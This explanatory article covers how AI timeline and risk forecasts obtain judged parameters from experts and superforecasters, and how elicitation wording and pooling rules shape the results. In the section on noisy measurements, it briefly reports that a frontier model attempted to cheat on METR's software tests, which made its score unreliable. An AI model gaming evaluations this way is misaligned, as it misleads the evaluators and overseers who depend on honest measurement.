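# Superforecasters and Domain Experts as Sources of Parameter Estimates in AI Forecasting

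## Why AI forecasts depend on judged numbers, and who supplies them

AI forecasters estimate when artificial intelligence will reach particular capabilities and how likely it is to cause particular harms. Some state a date or a probability directly. Others build a quantitative model, which splits the question into smaller ones (how fast systems are improving, how good they must become, how often an attack of a given type succeeds) and computes an answer from the parts. The model's numerical inputs are called parameters. Some parameters come from measurements. For the rest, the model's builders ask people, usually domain experts, chosen for their knowledge of the subject, or superforecasters, chosen for their measured accuracy on earlier forecasting questions. The result then depends on whom the builders asked and how they used the answers.

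### A number that no dataset contains

The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes forecasts of AI progress, maintains a model of when AI will automate coding, an event the group calls the arrival of an "Automated Coder". The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point where a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

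The group estimates that date by extrapolating a measurement by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR staff introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled humans on a set of tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The best models of that period had a 50% time horizon of around 110 minutes, and this figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The stricter 80% time horizon is based on tasks that the model completes 80% of the time.

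Forecasters can extrapolate a trend to a date only after someone has decided what level the trend must reach. One such threshold is the length of task an AI system must handle, at 80% reliability, before a company can do without its engineers. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project said in a discussion under the April 2026 update that his median estimate was 125 years of human work. His co-author Daniel Kokotajlo had put it at one year.

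The two answers are about seven doublings apart, which would take more than two and a half years at a steady 4.5 months per doubling. The difference is smaller in the model because both men's settings make later doublings faster than earlier ones. Replacing Kokotajlo's figure with Lifland's moves the forecast for the Automated Coder from October 2028 to December 2029. Lifland attributed the gap mostly to Kokotajlo's views that a lower success rate would suffice and that the relevant tasks are shorter. The two men differ on task length partly because they count time differently when many people work on a task in parallel.

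Both figures far exceed anything METR has observed. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, 31 of which take a human eight hours or longer. Only five take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. If a working year has 2,000 hours, Kokotajlo's threshold is over 100 times as long as 16 hours, and Lifland's is over 15,000 times as long.

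### Medians and intervals

A forecaster who is unsure of a parameter can express that uncertainty as a probability distribution, which spreads 100% probability over the possible values. The median is the value that the forecaster thinks the truth is equally likely to be above or below. The 80% interval is the range that the forecaster thinks has an 80% chance of containing the true value. By convention, it runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, leaving a 10% chance on either side.

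Lifland's forecast in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) had a median of mid-2032 and an 80% interval from mid-2027 to 2085. The median alone would not show that he thought the date could be decades later but only about five years earlier. Individual parameters can be even more uncertain. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) gave separate estimates of a similar threshold for the timelines model behind the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland's median was 10 years, with an interval from one month to 1,200 years, which put his median outside Jurkovic's 80% interval of 16 hours to two working years.

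### Why the parameters stay contested

The Automated Coder threshold is an extreme example of a judged parameter, but the model has others. Its builders say that only some of its parameter values rest on empirical data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". Thomas Kwa, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), counted 33 parameters in the model. He found that one of them, which governs whether successive doublings of the time horizon become easier, could by itself move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa's alternative has eight parameters, whose ranges he took from other models and from "asking around", so a simpler model still needs judgements, though fewer of them.

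Better measurement would help, but measurements of frontier models are noisy. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, runs from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is either 11.3 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR treats the model's attempts to cheat, and METR considers neither value reliable.

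Benchmark tasks also differ from workplace tasks. Lee observed that benchmark tasks are self-contained and easy to verify, whereas real work involves other people and changing goals. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used OpenAI's internal data to argue that the real research tasks its systems can handle are much shorter than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. If he is right, a forecaster must judge both how a benchmark score will grow and how it translates into useful work.

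In August 2026 the AI Futures Project conceded that it was unclear what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite value does. It instead gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. This is arguably a better measure because people can observe its present value, but the evidence on that value conflicts. Kokotajlo took 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly a lower bound, compared it with the average of 4 from an internal Anthropic survey, and settled on 2.

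Self-reports of this type deserve caution. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees put their speed-up as high as twelvefold. METR, which spent weeks examining the company's data, considered the polls very weak evidence because respondents had put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally. METR itself estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as in an earlier period, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. This is a different quantity from coding uplift, so a forecasting model that used one in place of the other would have the wrong input.

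People who build models of AI risk typically trace a path from an AI capability to a harm and assign a probability to each step, a method that nuclear engineers developed for reactor accidents. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out that engineers could list a reactor's failure modes in advance, which nobody can yet do for general-purpose AI. They add that for catastrophic risks, both the scenarios and the values of key parameters remain in dispute, and well-calibrated estimates are hard to get from domain experts.

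A forecasting dispute normally ends when the event happens or fails to happen. In AI forecasting that may take decades, as Lifland's figure of 2085 suggests, and some disputes may never be settled. If a forecast of human extinction by 2100 were correct, nobody would remain to score it. The Automated Coder milestone is also hard to score, though less so. A reader objected to the AI Futures Project that no company will actually face the choice between its engineers and its AI systems, so two people could disagree about whether the milestone had been reached. The group acknowledged the weakness but said the alternatives it had considered seemed worse.

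The builders also can't easily test their models on the past. Kwa thought it infeasible to test his own model this way because AI had automated very little of AI research before 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction and review. It describes the field as having too few forecasts whose outcomes are now known. It also notes that people with similar training, in the same organizations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. More data would therefore narrow some disagreements but not others.

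### Domain experts and superforecasters

A domain expert here means someone chosen for knowledge of the subject, whether or not anyone has scored their forecasts. On AI questions this may be an engineer at a leading company, an academic researcher, a cybersecurity specialist or a person who studies catastrophic risk. These experts are worth asking because they know how the systems work and may have seen results that outsiders have not. But someone who can build a system may not know when a better one will arrive. The AI Futures Project sees nothing close to a consensus among experts on when human-level AI will arrive, and doubts that most of them have thought much about forecasting it.

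A superforecaster is someone chosen for measured accuracy on many earlier forecasting questions. The term comes from the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led with colleagues. The project recruited thousands of volunteers for a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Participants estimated the probability of events such as a leader leaving office or two countries signing an agreement before a stated date. They could revise their forecasts as news came in, and the organizers scored the forecasts once the outcome was known. After each season, the project named roughly the top 2% of its participants superforecasters.

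Superforecasters earned the title by answering questions that mostly concerned geopolitics and economics, and most of these resolved within about a year. The questions had clear resolution criteria and often a usable history of similar events. A question about the task length needed to replace software engineers has none of these features. Whether a forecaster has been accurate is therefore a separate question from whether that accuracy bears on the parameter being estimated.

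The choice of forecasters can change an estimate considerably. In a 2022 tournament on existential risk, domain experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and superforecasters put it at 1%. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, discussed the gap with Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He said the superforecasters may know too little about the topic and the experts may be biased towards high estimates. He also said that nobody yet knows how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, so both figures could be wrong.

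### What a record of accuracy measures

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events an 80% chance, about 80% of them happen. Likewise, the forecaster's 80% intervals should contain the true value about 80% of the time. But a calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be wet.

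The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones as well as for calibration. For yes-or-no questions, a common version is

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and confident errors cost the most.

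Suppose two people forecast ten unrelated events that each have an 80% chance of happening. One says 80% every time and the other says 60%. If eight events happen, the first scores (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16 and the second scores (8 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.20, where a lower score is better.

But if only six happen, the scores are 0.28 and 0.24, and the worse forecaster wins. The chance of six or fewer is about 12%, and the chance of exactly seven, which produces a tie, is another 20%. So with ten questions, the better forecaster fails to come out ahead about one time in three, even though the other is wrong by 20 percentage points on every question. With a hundred questions, this happens about one time in a hundred. Smaller differences in skill take far more questions to detect. If the second person had said 75%, it would take roughly a thousand questions for the first person's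 expected lead to reach twice its standard error.

These figures assume that the questions are independent, but AI questions often are not. One strong model release can settle a dozen of them in the same direction, so a forecaster who was right about that release will seem to have made a dozen separate correct forecasts. Luck also matters more when organizers pick winners from a crowd, since some of the thousands of entrants will top the table by chance. The more convincing evidence for superforecasters is that most of them stayed near the top in the following season, on new questions.

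### Three decisions

Anyone who turns people's judgements into a parameter has to decide how to ask for them, how much weight to give each person and how to combine the answers. The AI Futures Project changed how it asked when it began asking its authors about coding uplift as well as the required task length.

Forecasters can weight other people's judgements informally. After a correction, surveys of Anthropic employees implied that the gain from AI coding assistance was doubling about every three and a half months. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months, in part because he deferred to Lifland and to the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose judgement he respects. A formal scheme would instead weight people by their forecasting scores, if they had answered enough resolved questions to have them.

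The rule for combining answers can matter as much as the answers. For thresholds of 1 year and 125 years, the ordinary average is 63 years, while the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 11 years. A modeller can also run the model on each number separately, which gives two dates and keeps the disagreement visible.

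## How the numbers are elicited, and how the wording changes them

People who estimate an unfamiliar quantity tend to be overconfident, so their 80% intervals contain the true value well under 80% of the time. They may also understand the question differently from the person who asked it. Analysts counter both problems with elicitation procedures, which are set sequences of questions and discussion.

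### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, follow it in building risk models for the non-profit SaferAI. In the investigate step, each expert works alone and answers four questions about the quantity:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
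3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, as a percentage, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values?

The extremes come before the best guess because people who start with a best guess tend to set their extremes too close to it. The confidence level comes last because people are better at judging an interval they have already given than at producing one to fit a required level.

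In the discuss step, a facilitator shows the group everyone's answers without names. The experts explain what could make the value very high or very low, share evidence and check that they have read the question the same way. Discussion can reveal differences in interpretation, such as how Lifland and Kokotajlo each counted parallel work, before anyone averages the numbers.

In the estimate step, each expert answers the four questions again in private, which makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague. The facilitator does not ask the group to agree. The analyst then aggregates the second set of answers, usually weighting them equally.

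### Converting an interval from 60% to 80%

Because experts choose their own confidence levels, the analyst has to convert their intervals to a common level before combining them. Suppose an expert is estimating how many months AI time horizons will take to double. Her lowest value is 4, her highest is 10, her best guess is 6 and her confidence is 60%. The usual rule stretches each side of the interval by the ratio of the two confidence levels:

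new lower bound = 6 − (6 − 4) × 80/60 = 3.3 months

new upper bound = 6 + (10 − 6) × 80/60 = 11.3 months

This assumes that an interval widens in proportion to its confidence level. That would be true if the expert gave each side of her best guess half the probability and thought all values on a given side equally likely. If she instead thinks values become less likely further from her best guess, as in a bell curve, the interval must widen more, and the simple rule makes her look more certain than she is. On a bell curve, moving from 60% to 80% confidence multiplies the interval's width by 1.52 instead of 1.33, which would give her an interval of 3.0 to 12.1 months.

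The rule works badly for parameters that span several orders of magnitude, as some in AI forecasting do. If an expert's best guess for a required task length is 10 years, with a range of 1 to 100 years at 60% confidence, the rule gives an 80% interval from minus 2 years to 130 years. Stretching the interval on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the value, gives about 6 months to 215 years. The expert's four answers don't determine which scale is right, so the analyst has to choose one.

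Rescaling also relies on the expert's stated confidence being accurate. If her 60% intervals contain the truth only 45% of the time, her 80% intervals will probably be too narrow as well.

### Delphi and SHELF

In the Delphi method, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously. A facilitator sends back a summary of the group's answers, often with reasons, and the experts revise their own. This repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers settle. The experts need not meet or know who else is taking part, so seniority and force of personality have less influence. The drawback is that they cannot question each other directly, as they can in IDEA's single round of discussion.

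The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) ends with one distribution that the whole group accepts. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020) describe the procedure in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*. The facilitator first trains the experts in probability and has them practise on a toy problem. The experts declare their vested interests and the evidence they are relying on. Each expert then privately gives a minimum, a maximum, a median and two quartiles (the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the probability). The facilitator fits a curve to each person's answers and shows the curves to the group, which discusses the differences and tries to settle on a single curve. The facilitator then explains what that curve implies, and the experts adjust it if they find this implausible.

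Experts who disagree strongly may never reach a common view, so SHELF asks them what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. They can agree on the answer while keeping their own opinions. Williams and colleagues note that a group may still end up with two distributions, one for each of two competing hypotheses, which the analyst must then use separately or combine mathematically. This seems likely for a parameter as contested as the threshold for automating coding. A single curve would also hide the disagreement from anyone who used the estimate later.

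### Do the procedures reduce overconfidence?

Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested the four-question format in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (2010). Across three studies, 79 specialists predicted either rates of infectious disease or the sizes of marine invertebrate populations. After conversion to 80% confidence, their intervals contained the true value 68% of the time, so the specialists were still overconfident by 12 percentage points, though less so than experts in earlier research.

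Two of the studies compared the four questions with a three-question format, in which the experimenter sets the confidence level in advance. The four questions produced less overconfidence, by an estimated 0.61 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 1.18), so the true benefit could be large or close to zero.

Hemming and colleagues tested the whole protocol in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018). They randomly assigned 76 people with varying expertise to eight groups, asked them to predict 14 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, and later scored both rounds of answers against the actual measurements. The group averages were almost always more accurate than individual answers, and the answers improved after discussion. But every group used IDEA, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the discussion from that of having a second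 attempt.

Williams and colleagues compared SHELF with mathematical averaging in 2019, while helping to plan a trial of a diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. Their experts also answered seed questions, whose answers the researchers knew and the experts did not. SHELF's group distributions scored best, ahead of an equal-weighted average and a performance-weighted one, and all three beat the individual experts. This was one elicitation on one medical topic. The experts also discussed their judgments before agreeing on the SHELF distributions, but not before the averages were taken, so SHELF's better score may be due more to the discussion than to the consensus.

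Researchers can score an interval only if they know the true value or will soon learn it, so these experiments used quantities that somebody had measured or was about to measure. Epidemiologists predicting next year's disease rates can look at last year's, whereas nobody has yet observed a company that could do without its programmers. The experiments give good reason to ask several people, to let them talk and to suspect that their intervals are too narrow. They cannot show how much to widen an interval for a parameter that has no precedent, or whether discussion makes a group's estimate of it more accurate, since a group that shares a mistaken assumption may become more confident in it by talking.

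### Tasks or occupations, years or probabilities

On AI questions, researchers can study wording effects more easily than accuracy, because they can compare answers to two versions of a question without knowing the right answer. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. The surveys ask about human-level AI in two ways. "High-level machine intelligence" is AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" is the point when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than humans.

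The surveys have consistently put full automation, when machines can do every occupation, decades later than high-level machine intelligence, when they can do every task. Yet an occupation is largely a bundle of tasks, so full automation should come no later. The figures below for 2022 and 2023 come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). The figures for the latest edition, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results.

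| Survey taken | 50% chance: every task | 50% chance: every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap between the dates for tasks and occupations has nearly halved, but it is still 56 years in the latest survey. The date for tasks moved by 19 years between 2016 and 2024, from 2061 to 2042. For a modeller taking a date from this survey, the choice of question therefore matters more than the choice of edition.

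According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large, though they think the different definitions and ways of asking contribute. People who read about occupations may consider whether employers would adopt the machines, even though the definition concerns only whether people could build them. Some respondents probably read it that way, since Sarma and colleagues did so in their RAND report, which describes full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

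AI Impacts also varies how it asks for the date. According to *AI Impacts 2023 expert survey on progress in AI*, half the participants gave the number of years until the chance of high-level machine intelligence reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that it would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. A person with settled beliefs would give matching answers to both versions. Grace reported a clear mismatch in the 2016 survey. The median answer for a 50% chance was 40 years, but participants asked for the chance at 40 years gave a median of 30%. Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing shifts answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

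The published date combines the two versions of the question. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve of rising probability over time to each person's three answers, then averages the curves. The 2023 survey's date of 2047 came from 1,714 such curves. Combining the versions is a reasonable compromise when nobody knows which is less biased, but it gives a date that neither would have produced alone. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving a range instead of a single median year, and suggests 2048 to 2103 for full automation.

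The sample also limits these results. For the latest edition, Portfolio reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, 1,580 of them from people who met its criteria. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used to find names. The answers were also about 21 months old when they appeared in September 2026, so they are a poor guide to what researchers think now. These problems affect the gaps between wordings less, because the same kinds of people answered each version.

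### Questions about very small probabilities

Wording also affects estimates of risk. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on the question's wording. In the Scientific American article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, some AI researchers said that the survey's framing and its funding from groups linked to effective altruism had biased it towards alarm.

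The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect when it asked members of the public about human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when people answered with a percentage. It was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times smaller, when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. Yarrow Bouchard (2025) cites this result in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*.

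The second version changed both the format and the comparisons, so the result does not show which mattered more. It also does not show that experts or superforecasters would shift as much. It does suggest that many people have no stable number in mind for a very unlikely event. People who think in whole percentages can hardly express a probability between 0% and 1%, and those who have just read the odds for lightning may pick a number close to them.

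### The error in the first LEAP report

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly collects forecasts from several hundred experts, 60 superforecasters and a large group from the public. In its first survey, participants read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. They estimated what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each description at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute's report presented this as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario.

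A share of votes is not the same as a probability. For example, a pollster may expect a candidate to get 55% of the vote and be 90% sure that she will win. Bouchard raised this problem in November 2025, and the pseudonymous blogger titotal worked through its consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

Suppose an expert believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She thinks that if progress is rapid, there is a 90% chance that most panellists will say so. If it is not, she thinks there is still a 20% chance that they will call it rapid. Her probability that the panel's verdict will be "rapid" is then

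0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.36

The result is 36%, even though the expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. LEAP actually asked what share of panellists would choose "rapid". If she expects 90% to choose it when progress is rapid and 20% when it is slower, her probability-weighted average is again 36%. That is her best answer if the organisers penalise squared errors, as LEAP does. If they penalised absolute errors, her best answer would be 20%, the share she expects in the more likely case.

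The published 23% reveals little about an expert's own beliefs, as running the same arithmetic backwards shows. If she expected vote shares of 90% and 20%, an answer of 23% would imply that she gave rapid progress about a 4% chance. If she expected shares of 60% and 5%, the same answer would imply about 33%. Participants may not have reasoned this way at all. The question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages, and titotal reports that one superforecaster admitted misreading it. The average probably mixes personal probabilities with forecasts of a vote, and nobody can now separate them.

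The institute corrected the report in November 2025. It now says that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger of the institute argued that the error did not greatly affect the report's main findings, each of which was supported by several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that the rest of the report remained valid but pointed out that few of its 18 questions dealt with AI progress in general, which made this one especially likely to be quoted.

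The institute asked about the panel's votes because organisers can count them and score the forecasts, even if people still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. Karger added that the question separates a stubborn expert's own view from what that expert expects colleagues to conclude. titotal replied that a single answer cannot separate the two, because someone who answers 50% may be unsure about AI progress or may think that the panel will vote at random.

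Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious. In it, AI systems could do about half of freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots could unload a dishwasher. With no option for less progress, participants might have treated the slow scenario as the minimum and raised their other estimates. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" also covered slower outcomes, and that some participants thought the slow scenario had already happened. The institute would have had to give a second group different scenarios to find out how much the choice of options mattered.

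titotal proposed asking experts for their own probabilities first and then adding a question about the panel's vote that organisers could score. Another solution is to ask about something that an outside body measures. In spring 2026 the institute asked when an AI model would reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours on METR's benchmark. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median dates of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. METR's measurements can settle who was closest, though not the threshold for automating coding.

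## The mathematics of combining estimates that disagree

Experts often still disagree at the end of an elicitation, so an analyst who needs one estimate has to choose a rule for combining their answers. Most rules give similar results when the answers are close, but when the answers differ by orders of magnitude, as they can on AI risk, the choice of rule can change the result by a large factor.

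### Four pooling rules

Suppose n experts give probabilities p₁ to pₙ for the same event. Each expert i has a weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. Under equal weighting each weight is 1/n, though analysts can also base the weights on past accuracy.

The linear pool is the weighted average of the probabilities:

pooled probability = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The geometric mean of odds uses odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 80% corresponds to odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4. If oᵢ stands for expert i's odds, then

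pooled odds = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ

and the pooled probability is the pooled odds divided by one plus the pooled odds. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer, so this rule is a type of logarithmic pool.

The median is the middle answer, or the average of the middle two when the number of experts is even.

Suppose three people estimate the chance that a particular problem will shut down an organisation within ten years, and they answer 10%, 0.1% and 0.001%. With equal weights, the linear pool gives 3.4%, while the geometric mean of odds and the median both give about 0.1%. If the lowest answer drops to 0.00001%, the linear pool and the median stay at 3.4% and 0.1%, but the geometric mean of odds falls to 0.02%.

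For dates and doubling times, experts give whole distributions instead of single probabilities. The linear pool then averages the heights of the experts' curves at each value x, and the logarithmic pool multiplies them:

linear pool: f(x) = w₁f₁(x) + … + wₙfₙ(x)

logarithmic pool: f(x) = k × f₁(x)^w₁ × … × fₙ(x)^wₙ

where k is the number that makes the total probability 1. Quantile averaging, the fourth rule, averages the experts' values instead of their probabilities. The analyst averages everyone's 10th percentiles, then everyone's medians, and so on for every level u:

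pooled value at level u = w₁Q₁(u) + … + wₙQₙ(u)

Another option is to take the median of the experts' values at each quantile level. With two experts, this gives the same result as equal-weighted quantile averaging.

Suppose expert A's median date for an AI milestone is 2030, with an 80% interval from 2028 to 2032, and expert B's median is 2040. Both distributions are bell curves. The table gives the pooled 80% interval when B is as sure as A and when B is much less sure.

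| Rule | B's interval is 2038–2042 | B's interval is 2030–2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 2029–2041 | 2028–2047 |
| Quantile averaging | 2033–2037 | 2029–2041 |
| Logarithmic pool | 2033–2037 | 2028–2033 |

The linear pool is a mixture, equivalent to tossing a coin to choose an expert and then drawing a date from that expert's distribution. When A and B are equally sure, the pooled curve has one peak at 2030 and another at 2040. The variance of the pooled curve is the average of the experts' variances plus the variance of their means, so disagreement widens the curve.

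In the same case, quantile averaging and the logarithmic pool produce a single peak at 2035 that is no wider than either expert's own. They put 80% of the probability between 2033 and 2037, a range to which A and B each gave less than 3%. Quantile averaging is sharper than the linear pool and keeps the experts' common shape, according to *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026). These properties are an advantage only if the disagreement is noise around a shared view. If A and B hold rival theories, the pooled forecast puts most of its probability on dates that both theories make unlikely.

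When B is less sure, the logarithmic pool nearly ignores B, because B's curve is almost flat across the dates that A considers likely. A confident expert therefore dominates the result, whether or not the confidence is justified. Williams and colleagues point out a more extreme problem: if one expert gives a value zero probability, the pool does too, whatever the other experts think. An expert who states a firm minimum and maximum can therefore rule out most of the others' range. If two experts' ranges do not overlap, the pool gives no distribution.

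### Why an average of good forecasts is too cautious

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that a weighted average of distinct, calibrated probability forecasts is never calibrated itself. It is underconfident, meaning it is too close to the middle.

Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening. Two forecasters each receive an independent clue that is right 80% of the time, so each says either 80% or 20%, and both are calibrated. When both say 80%, the event happens 94% of the time, because each clue multiplies the odds by 4, raising them from 1 to 1 to 16 to 1. Averaging the two forecasts gives only 80%, and so does taking the geometric mean of their odds.

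*Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) extended the result to whole distributions. The proof uses the percentile of the forecast at which the true value falls. For a calibrated forecaster, this percentile is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The linear pool's percentile is the weighted average of the experts' percentiles, and an average of percentiles that are not perfectly correlated varies less than the individual percentiles do. The true value therefore falls near the middle of the pooled distribution too often, so the distribution is too wide.

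The linear pool's excess width grows with the experts' disagreement. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) shows that the pool's underconfidence equals twice the experts' expected disagreement, as the paper measures it. It also proves that quantile averaging is underconfident, but less so.

These theorems assume calibrated experts, but the specialists in Speirs-Bridge's studies were overconfident. A rule that widens the pooled distribution offsets some of this overconfidence, which Gneiting and Ranjan think helps explain why linear pooling does well in practice. But the widening won't necessarily match the overconfidence. If all the experts' intervals are too wide, no choice of weights can make the linear pool narrow enough.

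Ranjan and Gneiting proposed correcting the linear pool with a beta transform, which adjusts the pooled probability using a curve that runs from 0 to 1. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) explains that setting the curve's two parameters, α and β, to 1 leaves the probability unchanged, while setting both to the same higher number pushes it away from 50%. In the example of the two clues, setting both to 3 turns 80% into the required 94%. Analysts fit the parameters to questions that have already resolved, so the quality of the correction depends on how closely those questions resemble the new one.

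### Pushing the pooled forecast towards 0 or 1

A simpler correction is extremizing, which moves a pooled forecast closer to 0 or 1. The analyst raises the pooled odds to a power d greater than 1:

extremized odds = (pooled odds)^d

For the forecasters with separate clues, an exponent of d = 2 turns odds of 4 (80%) into the correct odds of 16. If both had seen the same clue, 80% would already be right and d should be 1. The best exponent therefore depends on how much information the forecasters share. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) develops this explanation into a formal model.

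In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) give another reason to adjust forecasts this way, besides forecasters having separate information. Probabilities stop at 0 and 1, so random error in an estimate near either end has more room to push it towards the middle than away from it. Averaging many such estimates doesn't remove this bias.

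*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) introduces a pooling formula with one adjustable exponent and tests it on forecasts from over 1,300 experts. The formula, an extremized geometric mean of odds, had the best Brier score of the rules compared. In *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration* (Turner and colleagues, 2014), recalibrating each person's forecasts and then averaging the log odds improved the Brier score by 26.7% over a simple average.

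The right extremizing exponent may differ between groups. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, users found that an exponent of 2.5 worsened the log score while 1.5 improved it. By the site's own measure, the community's underconfidence was 22% before 2020 and only 4% afterwards, so an exponent fitted to the early questions would have been too high for the later ones. Jaime Sevilla (2021), in *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts*, therefore suggests extremizing only when a community's past forecasts were underconfident.

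Extremizing can also move an estimate in the wrong direction, because pushing it away from 50% assumes that forecasters started at 50%. Alex Mennen (2021), in *Average probabilities, not log odds*, imagines two experts who each collect independent evidence and end up at 25%. If both started at 50%, each has found 3-to-1 evidence against the event, and the combined estimate should be 10%. If both started at 10%, each has found 3-to-1 evidence in favour, and the combined estimate should be 50%. In the second case, the usual extremizing would lower the estimate below 25% instead of doubling it.

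In 2021, Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden proposed moving the average away from the forecasters' starting point by multiplying its distance from that point by a fixed factor. They assumed that each additional forecaster adds less new information than the last. Under that assumption, the factor with the best worst-case performance for large groups is about 1.73, the square root of 3. Their proof covers estimates of quantities, not odds, and Neyman thinks analysts should derive the exponent for odds from data when they can.

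For long-run AI questions, nobody has the resolved forecasts needed to fit an extremizing exponent, and people disagree about the starting point. AI forecasters also read many of the same papers and benchmark results, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people with separate information. This suggests extremizing little or not at all.

### Properties that no rule combines

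Statisticians also compare pooling rules by their formal properties, and Christian Genest and James Zidek reviewed this work in 1986. Only a rule that adopts one expert's view and ignores the rest can have all the properties that seem desirable.

Ideally, the pooled probabilities of mutually exclusive events should add up. In Mennen's example, exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25%. The linear pool gives every event 33.3%, but the geometric mean of odds gives every event 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. An analyst can rescale these to total 100%, but then the estimate for the first event depends on whether anyone asked about the other two.

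Another property, external Bayesianity, requires that updating each expert's estimate on new evidence and then pooling give the same answer as pooling first and then updating. Suppose two experts give an event probabilities of 90% and 10%. They then see evidence that had a 60% chance of appearing if the event was going to happen and a 20% chance if it was not. The experts move to 96% and 25%, which average 61%. Pooling first gives 50%, which the evidence raises to 75%. The linear pool therefore lacks this property, while the geometric mean of odds gives 75% in either order.

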